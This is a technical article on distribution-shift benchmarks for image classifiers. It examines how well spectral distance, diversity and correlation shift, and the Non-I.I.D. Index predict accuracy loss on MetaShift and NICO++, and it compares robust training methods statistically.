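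Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of a feature z in training and test, S the features that occur in only one set, and T the features that occur in both:

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either set.

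In the hardest version of MetaShift's indoor and outdoor experiment, if cats and dogs are equally common, 99% of the indoor animals in the training set are cats, compared with 50% in the test set. The inner sum for "indoor" is |0.99 − 0.50| + |0.01 − 0.50| = 0.98, and it is the same for "outdoor". Each setting has a probability of 0.5 in both sets, so the correlation shift is ½(0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.49. In the mildest version, where the minority share is 12%, the correlation shift is 0.38. The diversity shift is 0 in both versions because the test set has no new settings.

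The table compares this with two other changes. It assumes that the photographs within each combination of class and context are otherwise alike, that all labels are correct, and that the discrepancy distance allows every classifier:

| Change from training to test | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor cats and indoor dogs go from 1% to 50% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
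| Snow goes from 10% to 90% in every class | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All animals are with shelves, which are new | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the snow example, the images change a lot, but both of Ye and colleagues' measures are zero because snow already appears in the training data and is still just as weak a predictor of the class. A classifier might still lose accuracy if it has seen few animals in snow. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses the distinction, describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift. The snow example suggests the reverse, since it has covariate shift without diversity shift.

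To estimate the two quantities on real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which set an image came from, given the image and its label. The network needs the label because some differences between the sets appear only when the label and the setting are considered together. For example, half the images in each set may be indoors, but most of the indoor dogs may be in the test set. Ye and colleagues then reduce each image to eight features and estimate each set's density in that feature space. Regions where either set is almost absent count towards diversity shift, and regions where both are present count towards correlation shift.

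On Colored MNIST, the estimates match expectations. Reversing the association between colour and digit gave a correlation shift of 0.67, no diversity shift and an NI of 1.40. When Ye and colleagues kept the association the same but added a new colour to the test digits, the correlation shift was 0, the diversity shift was 0.93 and NI was 10.76. NI therefore detected both changes, but a single number couldn't show which kind had occurred.

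The method assumes that the features that determine the class are present in both sets and so add nothing to diversity shift. This assumption is less reliable for photographs than for coloured digits, because it fails when a context changes the object. For example, the white fur of NICO's polar bears would count as a new feature if polar bears appeared only in the test set.

Ye and colleagues place NICO among the datasets with mainly correlation shift. This classification applies to the fixed split they used rather than the whole collection. They also warn that a higher value on either measure doesn't mean a harder test. In their view, the values indicate which training methods are more likely to help.

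## Whether distance predicts the loss of accuracy

In the most direct test on photographs, Liang and Zou found that accuracy falls as the spectral distance between two contexts grows, as long as the task stays the same. Across different tasks, the same distance can go with a moderate loss or a very large one. Researchers therefore can't reliably estimate from distance alone how badly a classifier would do on, for example, dogs with shelves before training it.

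### Four tasks at growing distances

Liang and Zou built four tasks with two classes each. In each task they trained on four sets of photographs of the tested class, each further from the test context than the last, and kept the other photographs fixed. For the dog task, the four sets showed dogs with cabinets and beds, with bags and boxes, with benches and bikes, and with boats and surfboards. For the cup task, they tested on cups with coffee, and the training sets ranged from cups with knives and trays, the nearest, to cups with toilets and boxes, the furthest.

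Each run started from a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, that had already learned from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy after ordinary training (ERM), with the spectral distance in brackets:

| Test photographs | Other class in training | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129 dogs with shelves | cats with sofas and beds | 84.4% (0.44) | 60.5% (0.71) | 35.7% (1.12) | 24.0% (1.43) |
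| 161 trucks with airplanes | buses with clocks and traffic lights | 95.0% (0.81) | 86.3% (1.20) | 70.2% (1.42) | 60.9% (1.52) |
| 140 horses with barns | elephants with fences and rocks | 96.4% (0.44) | 82.1% (0.63) | 79.3% (0.89) | 72.9% (1.44) |
| 375 cups with coffee | bowls with fruits and trays | 88.8% (0.16) | 76.8% (0.47) | 40.1% (1.03) | 27.6% (1.31) |
| Dogs with shelves, ten classes | nine other animals | 76.2% (0.44) | 63.7% (0.71) | 44.8% (1.12) | 26.5% (1.43) |

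For the last row, Liang and Zou added eight animals, such as bears, cows and zebras, to the cats and dogs.

Accuracy falls at every step in all five rows. If distance were unrelated to accuracy, four results would come out in this order once in 24 times, and all four two-class tasks would do so about once in 330,000 times. The evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because Liang and Zou don't explain how they picked these 16 training sets from the many that MetaShift allows, and they may well have picked clear cases to demonstrate the distance measure.

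The order doesn't depend on ERM. Across ERM and the four other training methods tested, accuracy rises in only one of the 75 steps from one distance to the next, when one method goes from 86.3% to 90.1% on the trucks between distances 0.81 and 1.20.

Some of the steps are small enough to be due to chance. For example, the drop in accuracy for horses from 82.1% to 79.3% is a difference of about four photographs. The table also has no result for a distance of zero, which would require training on some of the dogs with shelves and testing on the rest. It therefore shows how accuracy changes with distance, but not how much accuracy is already lost with the nearest training set.

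### The same distance, very different losses

At a distance of about 1.4, accuracy is 24.0% for the dogs, 70.2% for the trucks and 72.9% for the horses. To see how well distance does across tasks, one can pool the 16 results from the two-class tasks and compute the correlation between distance d and accuracy a. The mean distance is 0.939 and the mean accuracy is 0.676, which gives

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2\;\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}=\frac{-0.902}{\sqrt{2.800\times 0.850}}\approx -0.58$$

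Distance therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy (0.58² ≈ 0.34). The best straight line through the 16 points predicts 52% accuracy for the dogs at distance 1.43, which is 28 points too high, and 51% for the horses at 1.44, which is 22 points too low. The line's typical error is about 19 points.

Within each task, the relationship is much tighter, but its slope varies:

| Task | Correlation | Accuracy lost per 0.1 of distance |
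|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | −0.99 | 6.1 points |
| Buses and trucks | −0.95 | 4.7 points |
| Elephants and horses | −0.88 | 2.0 points |
| Bowls and cups | −1.00 | 5.6 points |
| All 16 results | −0.58 | 3.2 points |

Subtracting each task's averages first strengthens the pooled correlation to −0.93. So distance is useful for ordering one task's training sets from mild to severe shift, but it gives little idea of how large the drop in accuracy will be for a new pair of classes.

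One reason may be that distances for different classes aren't on the same scale. It also matters how similar the objects look. Elephants and horses are easy to tell apart, so learning the scene helps a network less, while a cup can look a lot like a bowl. Even within a task, the loss isn't proportional to distance. Accuracy on the horses falls 14 points over the first 0.19 of distance and only 9 over the next 0.81.

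The size of the drop also depends on the network. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, repeated the cat and dog task with a larger network, ResNet-50:

| Distance | 0.44 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Liang and Zou | 84.4% | 60.5% | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-50, Yao and colleagues | 80.1% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 33.2% |

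The order is the same, but accuracy falls by 47 points instead of 60. The larger network may not be the only cause of this difference, because Yao and colleagues use worst-group accuracy for MetaShift, and their photographs may differ too. Liang and Zou are among their co-authors, so this repetition is useful but not independent.

*Control+Shift* (2024) describes a similar pattern in generated images. It measured the distance from shifted images to their nearest neighbours in the training set. In variants of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy was roughly proportional to this distance, but the slope differed between models and was gentler for those trained with altered copies of the images. So even where the relationship is nearly linear, one has to test a model at a few distances before predicting its accuracy at others.

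### When indoors becomes a sign of "cat"

The cats in the training set always appear with sofas or beds, so if the training dogs appear with boats instead, an indoor setting becomes a reliable sign of a cat. A dog with a shelf is then unfamiliar, and its indoor setting also wrongly suggests a cat. Spectral distance measures only the unfamiliarity.

The results suggest that the misleading setting causes much of the loss of accuracy. The 24% accuracy at the farthest distance is nearly six standard errors below what guessing would give on 129 photographs, and the 36% at the next-farthest distance is also too low to be explained by guessing. The network had also been trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs, so it probably had the features to recognize them, but it could fit the training set mostly without those features.

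A simple calculation suggests how much of the drop the misleading setting could account for. Suppose the network recognizes the animal in a share k of the test photographs and relies on the setting in the rest. If the setting always suggests "cat", the network is right only when it recognizes the animal, so k equals the accuracy, 0.24. If the setting favored neither animal, the network would get half of the other photographs right by chance, and accuracy would be 0.24 + 0.76/2 = 0.62. On these assumptions, the misleading setting accounts for 38 points of the 60-point drop. The real split is probably less neat, since a network can combine both cues in the same photograph.

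The test set contains only dogs, so a network that labelled every unfamiliar picture "cat", regardless of setting, would also score below half. Liang and Zou didn't test the network on cats in outdoor settings that were new to it, a test that would separate the two explanations. The network should label many of these cats "dog" if it relies on the setting, but should get them right if it has a general lean towards "cat".

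The other tasks fit the first explanation fairly well. Cups are the only other objects whose accuracy falls below 50%, and they also have a misleading test context. Cups with coffee are usually on tables or trays, like the training bowls, while the farthest training cups are with toilets and boxes. Accuracy on trucks and horses never falls below 60%. Trucks with airplanes are presumably at airports, which don't look much like the streets where the training buses are. The horse case is less clear, because barns often have fences near them, and the training elephants are also shown with fences.

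The ten-class version adds eight classes, which should make the task harder. Accuracy does fall at the nearest distance, from 84.4% to 76.2%, but the ten-class network does slightly better at the other three distances, for example with 44.8% instead of 35.7% at 1.12. This may be because, with cows and zebras in the training set, "outdoors" no longer separates dogs from every other animal, so the network has to learn more about dogs themselves. The differences are small for 129 photographs, and Liang and Zou don't report how many of the misclassified dogs were taken for cats.

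An experiment on NICO strengthened the correlation between context and class without making the test contexts any newer. *D4C* (2024) trained VGG16, an older standard network, on eight contexts and tested it on the other two. It then removed some of the training images to strengthen the correlation and trained the network again. Accuracy fell from 48.7% to 37.8% for animals and from 58.2% to 41.9% for vehicles. The reduced training set was also smaller, which must explain some of the loss. A third training set, cut to the same size without strengthening the correlation, would show how much.

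Yao and colleagues designed a training method, LISA, to break associations of this kind. For MetaShift, it blends pairs of training images that share a class but not a context, such as a dog with a boat and a dog with a surfboard. LISA scored 81.3%, 69.7%, 54.2% and 37.5% at the four distances. Its lead over ERM grew from 1.2 points at the nearest distance to 4.3 at the farthest. (The gain of 9.6% that they print for the farthest distance is relative to the best other method, and amounts to 3.3 points.)

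"Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation", which introduced LISA, suggests that removing information about the context helps more when the shift is larger. That is plausible, but blending two images of dogs outdoors never produces a dog indoors. An indoor setting therefore still perfectly predicts a cat in LISA's training data, which may be why the gain is so modest.

### Moving both classes together

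A better control would show cats and dogs in the same context within each training set. For example, both animals would appear with beds in one training set and with benches in the next, and the test set would show both with shelves. The context would then never indicate the animal, so a drop in accuracy couldn't come from a misleading association between context and animal.

Diversity shift and correlation shift, the two measures by Ye and colleagues, show the difference. The table counts only "indoors" and "outdoors" as features, and assumes equal numbers of cats and dogs in both training and test:

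| Training contexts | Spectral distance for dogs | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with sofas and beds, dogs with cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats with sofas and beds, dogs with boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Both with boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, half of the training images and none of the test images are outdoors, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Indoor images make up half of the training set and all of the test set. None of the indoor animals in the training set are dogs, compared with half of those in the test set, so the correlation shift is ½ × √(0.5 × 1) × (0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.35. The spectral distance for dogs is the same in the second and third rows, although the test setting is misleading in the second and new in the third.

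If accuracy on the dogs recovered when the cats moved outdoors too, the main cause of the drop would be the association between setting and animal, whereas if it stayed low, the main cause would be the unfamiliar setting. A researcher should report accuracy for each animal separately, because a general tendency to answer "dog" or "cat" would raise one score and lower the other.

Finding the photographs is the hard part, because few people have pictures of cats with surfboards. A builder would have to choose outdoor contexts in which both animals appear, such as benches or cars. The cats in those photographs might also be unusual, for instance smaller in the frame. This kind of control is easier with NICO++, because its ten common contexts cover every class.

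Ye and colleagues' estimates for real images suggest that the problem isn't unique to MetaShift. In their NICO split, which ties animals and vehicles to different contexts, they estimated correlation shift at 0.24 (± 0.08) and diversity shift at 0.11 (± 0.06). A distance that measured only how new the test contexts are would miss the correlation shift, which is the larger of the two.

Researchers could also adapt spectral distance to take account of the cats' training contexts. The dogs' meta-graph usually contains these contexts too, as subsets such as dog(sofa) and dog(bed), so one can measure how far the test context, dog(shelf), is from both the dogs' and the cats' training contexts. Suppose dog(sofa + bed) is about as close to dog(shelf) as dog(cabinet + bed) is, at 0.44. Then the test context is about 1.0 closer to the cats' contexts than to the dogs' when the training images show dogs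 with boats, and the difference is about zero when they show dogs with cabinets and beds. Anyone with the tags could compute this difference for all 16 training sets and see whether it explains the differences between tasks better than distance alone.

### When distant contexts help

The four tasks use only one or two contexts per class in training. Real training sets usually have more, and in that case the most useful image to add isn't necessarily the one closest to the test data.

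Liang and Zou sampled 48 subsets of cats and dogs. They used 26 for training, with 50 images from each, and tested both on held-out images from those 26 and on the other 22 subsets. A network learns in small steps, each from a batch of images. After every step, they recorded how much the loss had changed on each test subset and which training subsets the batch had come from. They then used linear regression to estimate each training subset's contribution, roughly as

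$$\text{fall in loss on subset } v=\sum_{s=1}^{26}\beta_{sv}\,n_s+\text{error}$$

where n_s is the number of images in the batch from training subset s. A positive β means that training on s helps with v, and a negative one means that it hurts. They call the negative cases *training conflicts*.

The clearest conflicts were between indoor cats and indoor dogs. That makes sense, because a training step that teaches the network to associate indoor settings with cats makes indoor dogs harder to recognize. But dog(animal), whose photographs are mostly outdoors, gained most from indoor subsets such as dog(sheet) and less from outdoor ones such as dog(truck), which is the opposite of what one would expect from closeness.

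Liang and Zou suggest that the conflicts may force the network to learn features that generalize. A network trained on both animals indoors can't rely on the setting and has to use features of the animal itself, which then helps outdoors too. A simpler possibility is that one more outdoor dog may teach the network very little because the training set already has others. The regression measures the value of an extra image given the other 25 subsets, and an outdoor dog might be worth much more in a training set that had none.

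The example also comes from one column of a large table without error bars. Dog(truck) is an odd subset to compare with, since training on it conflicted with every other dog subset, perhaps because the truck is often the main object in the picture. The result is a good reason not to assume that nearby contexts are always the best training data, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

In the same experiment, training on cat(faucet) and dog(frisbee) had little effect on other subsets. When Liang and Zou removed both from training and tested on them, accuracy was 98.1% and 96.6%. They conclude that these subsets are easy. If so, distance also leaves out the difficulty of the test photographs. The cats with faucets may also have been easy because similar photographs of cats in bathrooms were still in the training set.

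In a comparable case on NICO++, Zhang and colleagues trained models on two sets of six contexts. Both sets include grass, water, rock and indoor. One adds autumn and dim, and the other adds sand and outdoor. By name, "dim" is surely the closest of these to "dark". Yet a ResNet-50 classified 76.3% of the dark images correctly after training on the set with dim, and 78.1% after training on the other set. With a ResNet-18 the gap was larger, at 66.0% and 70.0%. Choosing the set that seemed closer to dark would therefore have given lower accuracy with both models. The names may be a poor guide to how similar the photographs are, and the sand and outdoor images may have made up for the missing dim ones through variety or number.

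### The Non-I.I.D. Index and errors on NICO

He et al. report a correlation of 0.95 between the Non-I.I.D. Index (NI) and test error, much stronger than the pooled correlation for spectral distance. But they measured it on ImageNet, not NICO. They drew three samples of ten animal classes and compared NI with test error across classes. Their p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ is consistent with a correlation calculated across all 30 classes.

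In all of these samples, the training and test images of each class were of the same breed or subtype, so none had a deliberate change of context. If a network overfits one class more than another, meaning that it learns details of the training images that don't recur in new ones, both NI and test error will be higher for that class. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences in overfitting between classes.

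The tests on NICO itself do involve contexts. He and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch in three experiments with different kinds of shift:

| Experiment | Accuracy, mildest to most severe | Range of NI |
|---|---|---|
| Animals: one context dominates training 5:1, test mixture varies from 4:1 to 1:5 | 43.2% to 37.2% | 4.17–4.53 |
| Vehicles: training covers from seven down to three contexts, test covers all | 44.0% to 40.6% | 4.13–4.34 |
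| Vehicles: test contexts are new, dominant ratio in training rises from 1:1 to 5:1 | 37.1% to 33.7% | 4.44–4.90 |

Accuracy falls as NI rises in all three experiments, but the rate varies. For each 0.1 rise in NI, accuracy falls by about 1.7 points in the first two experiments and by only 0.7 in the third. The true rates may differ, because the NI ranges might all be for animals. The random split's range in the same list, 3.81–3.93, includes the animals' average of 3.85 but not the vehicles' 3.20.

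In the first experiment, accuracy falls because the test contains fewer images from the context that dominates training, a much simpler explanation than distance and a sufficient one. Suppose a network classifies 58% of images correctly in that context and 37% in the other nine. The dominant context makes up 31% of the test at a ratio of 4:1 and about 2% at 1:5, so accuracy would fall from about 43% to 37% with no change in the network. The same calculation reproduces the three results in between to within about a percentage point.

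The third experiment keeps the test contexts equally new and changes only how lopsided the training set is. As the dominant ratio rises from 1:1 to 5:1, accuracy falls from 37.07% to 35.20%, 34.53%, 34.13% and finally 33.73%. The loss is small, and more than half of it comes at the first step.

The larger gap is between these results and the vehicles' 63.0% on a random split. Even with a balanced training set, accuracy falls by 26 points in the new contexts, though part of that drop is probably due to less training data. At a 5:1 ratio, with 200 images in the dominant context and 40 in each of the other six, there are 440 images per class and about 4,000 altogether, compared with 8,000 for the random split. If He and colleagues used the same training set size for every ratio, as they say they did within each setting, the balanced set was equally small.

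A fairer test of NI would use features from a network trained on other photographs, so that overfitting couldn't raise both NI and the error. It would compare NI with test error across many pairs of NICO contexts, using equal numbers of training images.

### A bound of 49 points and a gap of 8

The upper bound for NICO++ limits how much a classifier's error can grow from the training contexts to the test contexts, but it doesn't predict the actual increase. By the published estimates, the error should rise by at most 49 percentage points.

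Zhang and colleagues observed a much smaller gap. A ResNet-50 trained with ERM on images from six contexts (grass, water, rock, autumn, indoor and dim) correctly classified 77.50% of the images from the other four. An "oracle", the same network trained on other photographs from those four contexts, got 85.55%, which is 8 points higher. The gap was 7 points with the other set of six training contexts. With a ResNet-18, the gaps for the two sets were 12 and 10 points.

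These figures don't contradict the bound, but they don't test it closely. Zhang and colleagues estimated the two shifts from two training contexts and two test contexts, with networks trained from scratch, whereas the comparison with the oracle uses six training contexts and four test contexts. The bound also concerns the difference between a single classifier's error on new images from its training contexts and its error on the test contexts, but the comparison uses the oracle, a different classifier, as a substitute.

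A limit of 49 points would be compatible with almost any result, so a researcher can't use it to predict which contexts will be hard. The gap to the oracle was 5 points for sand, 7 for winter, 8 for dark and 11 for outdoor. Testing whether covariate shift predicts that order would require a separate estimate of the shift for each of these four test contexts, but the published estimate is a single number for the whole dataset.

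### Predictions that use the test images

Some methods estimate a trained classifier's accuracy from unlabelled test images, for example by using the classifier's confidence in its predictions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, including a version of NICO++ with six contexts. It counted a method as effective if the rank correlation between its estimates and the true accuracies, which compares only their order, was above 0.7. Almost all ten methods were effective on NICO++, but fewer than half worked well on datasets whose shifts came from how people collected the images.

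*ODP-Bench* attributes the good results to NICO++ having mostly covariate shift and little concept shift. That may be right, but the estimate of concept shift partly reflects how well trained networks generalize to new contexts. The explanation may then be only that accuracy is easier to predict where networks generalize fairly well.

A dataset builder can compute spectral distance before training a classifier, but methods that predict accuracy from a classifier's confidence need the trained classifier. A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the predicted accuracies are right, because the order would still be perfect if every prediction were exactly 20 points too high.

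*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) found a weaker relationship between distance and performance in networks that predict how the visual cortex responds to images. Training and test images differed in properties such as hue or contrast. The best of the distance measures it compared was based on how close each test image is to the training images in a network's features, and had a rank correlation of −0.45 with performance. The rank correlation for the 16 pooled MetaShift results is −0.62. Both results suggest that distance partly predicts performance across different tasks, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

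No one seems to have independently tested spectral distance on a large number of MetaShift tasks. A researcher could draw 200 pairs of training and test contexts at random, with both classes in the same contexts, and compare distance with accuracy. Choosing the pairs at random would avoid suspicion of hand-picking. The test would take little compute, since Liang and Zou report that each of their training runs took less than an hour.

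## Comparing training methods and reading the scores

Liang and Zou also tested whether training methods other than ERM could prevent the loss of accuracy in new contexts. ERM did best when the shift was small, and no alternative was consistently best when it was large. Most of these comparisons use too few photographs to rank the methods. NICO++ has enough test photographs, and the best method on it recovers about a quarter of the accuracy lost in new contexts.

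### What the alternatives change

ERM ignores which context each training image came from. The four alternatives in the MetaShift experiments need the images sorted into *domains*, for example one domain per context.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) adds a penalty when the best final layer for one domain differs from the best final layer for another. The aim is to discourage features whose link to the class changes between domains. *GroupDRO*, from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds, gives more weight to whichever domain has the highest loss. In effect it minimises the loss on the worst domain g, which has n_g images:

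$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{GroupDRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

CORAL and CDANN are both designed to make the network's features look the same in every domain. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the features' averages and covariances. CDANN trains a second network to identify the domain from the features, and trains the main network to produce features that prevent this.

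None of these methods can supply photographs that the training set lacks. In the hardest dog task, the cats appear with sofas and beds, and the dogs appear with boats and surfboards. If each context is a domain, every domain contains only one animal, so making the domains look alike would remove differences between cats and dogs. If one domain combines the sofa cats with the boat dogs, and another combines the bed cats with the surfboard dogs, then "indoors means cat" is true in both, so IRM would not rule it out.

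### A lead of one photograph

ERM had the highest accuracy at the smallest distance in all four two-class tasks. At the largest distance, a different method led in almost every task:

| Method | Nearest, average of four tasks | Dogs (1.43) | Trucks (1.52) | Horses (1.44) | Cups (1.31) | Farthest, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.2% | 24.0% | 60.9% | 72.9% | 27.6% | 46.4% |
| IRM | 87.6% | 34.1% | 63.4% | 75.0% | 40.4% | 53.2% |
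| GroupDRO | 87.6% | 26.4% | 66.5% | 74.3% | 30.3% | 49.4% |
| CORAL | 87.6% | 30.2% | 64.0% | 77.1% | 27.4% | 49.7% |
| CDANN | 86.8% | 32.6% | 58.4% | 77.9% | 28.0% | 49.2% |

On the dogs at the nearest distance, ERM scored 84.4% and GroupDRO 83.7%. With 129 test photographs, that is a difference of one photograph. The standard error of an accuracy a on n photographs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.844\times0.156}{129}}\approx 0.032$$

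or about 3 percentage points, so the result gives no reason to prefer either method. ERM's lead over the runner-up was also one photograph for trucks, three for horses and about two for cups.

ERM's lead across all four tasks is better evidence than its lead in any one. If all five methods were equally good, one of them would come first in all four tasks about once in 125 times. The runner-up varies from task to task. Averaged over the four tasks, ERM leads each alternative by about 4 points, or roughly two standard errors. The alternatives probably do reduce accuracy slightly when the shift is small, as Liang and Zou suggest, because they restrict what the network can learn.

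At the largest distance, the alternatives beat ERM in 14 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because all four alternatives on each task are compared with the same ERM result. An unlucky ERM run would make all four look good. The scores for dogs, trucks and horses correspond to whole numbers of photographs, which suggests that each comes from a single training run, not an average.

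IRM's 13-point lead over ERM on the 375 cup photographs is too large to attribute to the choice of test photographs. IRM also gained 10 points on the dogs, the other task where the test context was misleading. That would fit IRM's purpose, but the advantage doesn't hold at the third distance, one step closer. There, CORAL led on both tasks with about 48% on each, while IRM scored 38.0% on dogs and 42.6% on cups. CORAL then fell to 30.2% and 27.4% at the farthest distance. Such swings may come from differences between training runs, which only repeated runs could measure.

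Repeated runs wouldn't solve the shortage of test photographs, though. If two methods score near 80% and make their errors independently, a researcher would need about 3,200 photographs for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors. Methods tested on the same photographs tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces the number needed. If they disagree on only one photograph in ten, about 1,000 would be enough. MetaShift has many classes, so pooling results from a few dozen tasks would be a practical way to reach that number.

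### Worst-group accuracy when minorities are rare

In the hardest version of the indoor and outdoor experiment, where outdoor cats and indoor dogs make up 1% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 56.2% for ERM and 62.5% for CDANN. Each group has 144 test photographs, so CDANN's lead is nine photographs, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points. If the same group is worst for both methods, the lead would be convincing only if they disagreed on about 17 photographs or fewer (at 17, CDANN would be right on 13 and ERM on 4). Liang and Zou don't report how often the methods disagree.

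They did, however, run two more versions, one with ten animals and one built from COCO:

| Worst-group accuracy, 1% minority | Cats and dogs | Ten animals | Cats and dogs from COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.2% | 33.9% | 45.2% |
| IRM | 52.8% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| GroupDRO | 57.6% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| CORAL | 59.7% | 38.6% | 56.5% |
| CDANN | 62.5% | 56.7% | 52.7% |

CDANN's 23-point lead over ERM in the ten-animal version is more than three standard errors, and GroupDRO's 18-point lead is nearly as clear. Both methods beat ERM in all three versions. This is decent evidence that some methods help when minority groups are very rare, and Liang and Zou's summary that there is no consistent winner somewhat understates it. The evidence doesn't extend to milder imbalances. With minorities at 6% or 7%, CDANN tied with ERM in the first version and was slightly behind in the other two.

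The ERM baseline in these tables differs slightly from ordinary training. Liang and Zou used DomainBed, a software package for comparing training methods, and they note that its version of ERM shows the network images from small domains more often than those domains' share of the data would imply. If the 17 minority images form one domain, the other 1,683 form another, and each training batch takes equally from both, the network would see each minority image 99 times as often as each majority image. Plain ERM on the same photographs might well score lower than 56.2%, so the alternatives' advantage over it could be larger than the tables show.

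### NICO++'s main comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on NICO++, using a ResNet-50 for each. The first two columns below come from two ways of dividing the ten common contexts into six for training and four for testing. In the first, the test contexts are sand, winter, outdoor and dark, and in the second they are autumn, winter, dark and dim. The last two columns are the "random" and "compositional" splits, in which training contexts differ between classes:

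| Method | First split | Second split | Random | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.50% | 79.20% | 74.19% | 78.01% |
| SWAD | 79.54% | 79.82% | 75.62% | 76.97% |
| EoA | 79.32% | 80.76% | 76.22% | 79.62% |
| StableNet | 78.85% | 80.12% | 77.37% | 78.19% |
| CORAL | 79.09% | 80.67% | – | – |
| GroupDRO | 77.61% | 79.17% | – | – |
| IRM | 68.33% | 70.25% | – | – |
| Oracle | 85.55% | 86.29% | 84.60% | 86.18% |

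SWAD averages the network's parameters over many training steps, and EoA combines several networks averaged in a similar way. StableNet reweights the training images so that features depend less on one another.

The differences here are smaller than in MetaShift but measured much more precisely. If the four test contexts contain about 65,000 of the roughly 164,000 images in the common contexts, the standard error is about 0.16 points. SWAD's 2.04-point lead over ERM on the first split is therefore well beyond sampling error, but its 0.22-point lead over EoA isn't. EoA is ahead on the other three splits, and SWAD falls below ERM on the compositional one, so EoA has the better overall record.

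On the first split, ERM scores about 8 points below the oracle, which is the same network trained on other photographs from the test contexts. SWAD recovers 2.04 of those points, about a quarter. A better network could score higher than the oracle.

Some of SWAD's gain may not be specific to new contexts, because averaging parameters often improves accuracy on familiar kinds of images too. A researcher could check this by training the oracle with SWAD as well. If the oracle's accuracy also rose by two points, SWAD would be a generally better training method that leaves the gap between familiar and new contexts unchanged.

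StableNet beats ERM by 3.2 points on the random split, where contexts can become misleading clues, but by only 0.2 points on the compositional split, where they mostly can't. One would expect this pattern from a method that weakens the dependence between features. Several of NICO++'s creators also developed StableNet, so an independent replication would be useful.

IRM is 9 points below ERM on both of the first two splits, although it had the best average at the largest distances in MetaShift. The strength of its penalty may explain the low scores, because a very strong penalty can keep the network from fitting the training images at all, and the right strength isn't known in advance. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 100,000, and the best version of IRM scored about the same as ERM on MetaShift. The NICO++ result is therefore poor evidence that IRM itself is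 harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also report how much each method's accuracy varies between contexts, because they think a reliable model should do equally well in all of them. On the first split, MMLD, a method that groups the training images into domains by itself, had the lowest standard deviation, at 1.57 points compared with 3.05 for ERM. Part of that reduction came from a 4.5-point drop on sand, ERM's best context, so a lower standard deviation is useful only if accuracy also rises in the weaker contexts.

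### Choosing a model by its test score

Training the same network three times gives three slightly different accuracies, because each run starts from a different random seed, which affects things like the order of the images. Reporting the best of three runs overstates the method's accuracy by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and reporting the best of ten overstates it by about 1.5.

Picking the best of several runs inflates a score more when the runs vary more. ERM's standard deviation between seeds was 0.82 points on PACS, which mixes photographs with artwork, and 0.10 on NICO++. Picking the best of ten runs would add about 1.3 points on PACS but only about 0.15 on NICO++. SagNet, another method, had a standard deviation of 2.44 on PACS, so picking the best of ten runs would add nearly 4 points, which is more than most methods' lead over ERM.

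The same problem occurs within a single run, because researchers have to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Zhang and colleagues found that making these choices with knowledge of the test contexts raised ERM's score by 2.66 points on PACS and 0.39 on NICO++. For FACT, another method, the gain on NICO++ was 1.09 points, about half of SWAD's lead. Comparisons are therefore less sensitive to this knowledge on NICO++ than on PACS, but a method can still gain an unfair advantage if researchers use test scores to choose settings for that method alone.

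Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability to NICO++'s small concept shift. The dataset's size is a simpler explanation and may account for some of it. When a network's predictions for individual photographs change from one run to the next, the changes cancel out better in a large test set.

### SubpopBench: the same methods on MetaShift and NICO++

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues gave each method a fairer chance than a single run with default settings. They tried 16 random combinations of settings per method, chose the best on validation images, and trained it again with three seeds. In their main comparison, the methods didn't know which context each image came from. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of them, with Waterbirds for comparison:

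| Method | MetaShift | NICO++ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.1 ± 0.8 | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 69.1 ± 4.7 |
| GroupDRO | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 31.1 ± 0.9 | 73.1 ± 0.4 |
| Mixup | 79.0 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 4.1 | 77.5 ± 0.7 |
| DFR | 81.4 ± 0.1 | 38.0 ± 3.8 | 89.0 ± 0.2 |
| ReWeightCRT | 85.1 ± 0.4 | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 76.3 ± 0.2 |
| LfF | 72.3 ± 1.3 | 28.8 ± 2.0 | 75.0 ± 0.7 |

Mixup trains on blends of two images. DFR and ReWeightCRT first train a network in the usual way, then retrain only its last layer on balanced or reweighted data. LfF trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to images the biased network misclassifies.

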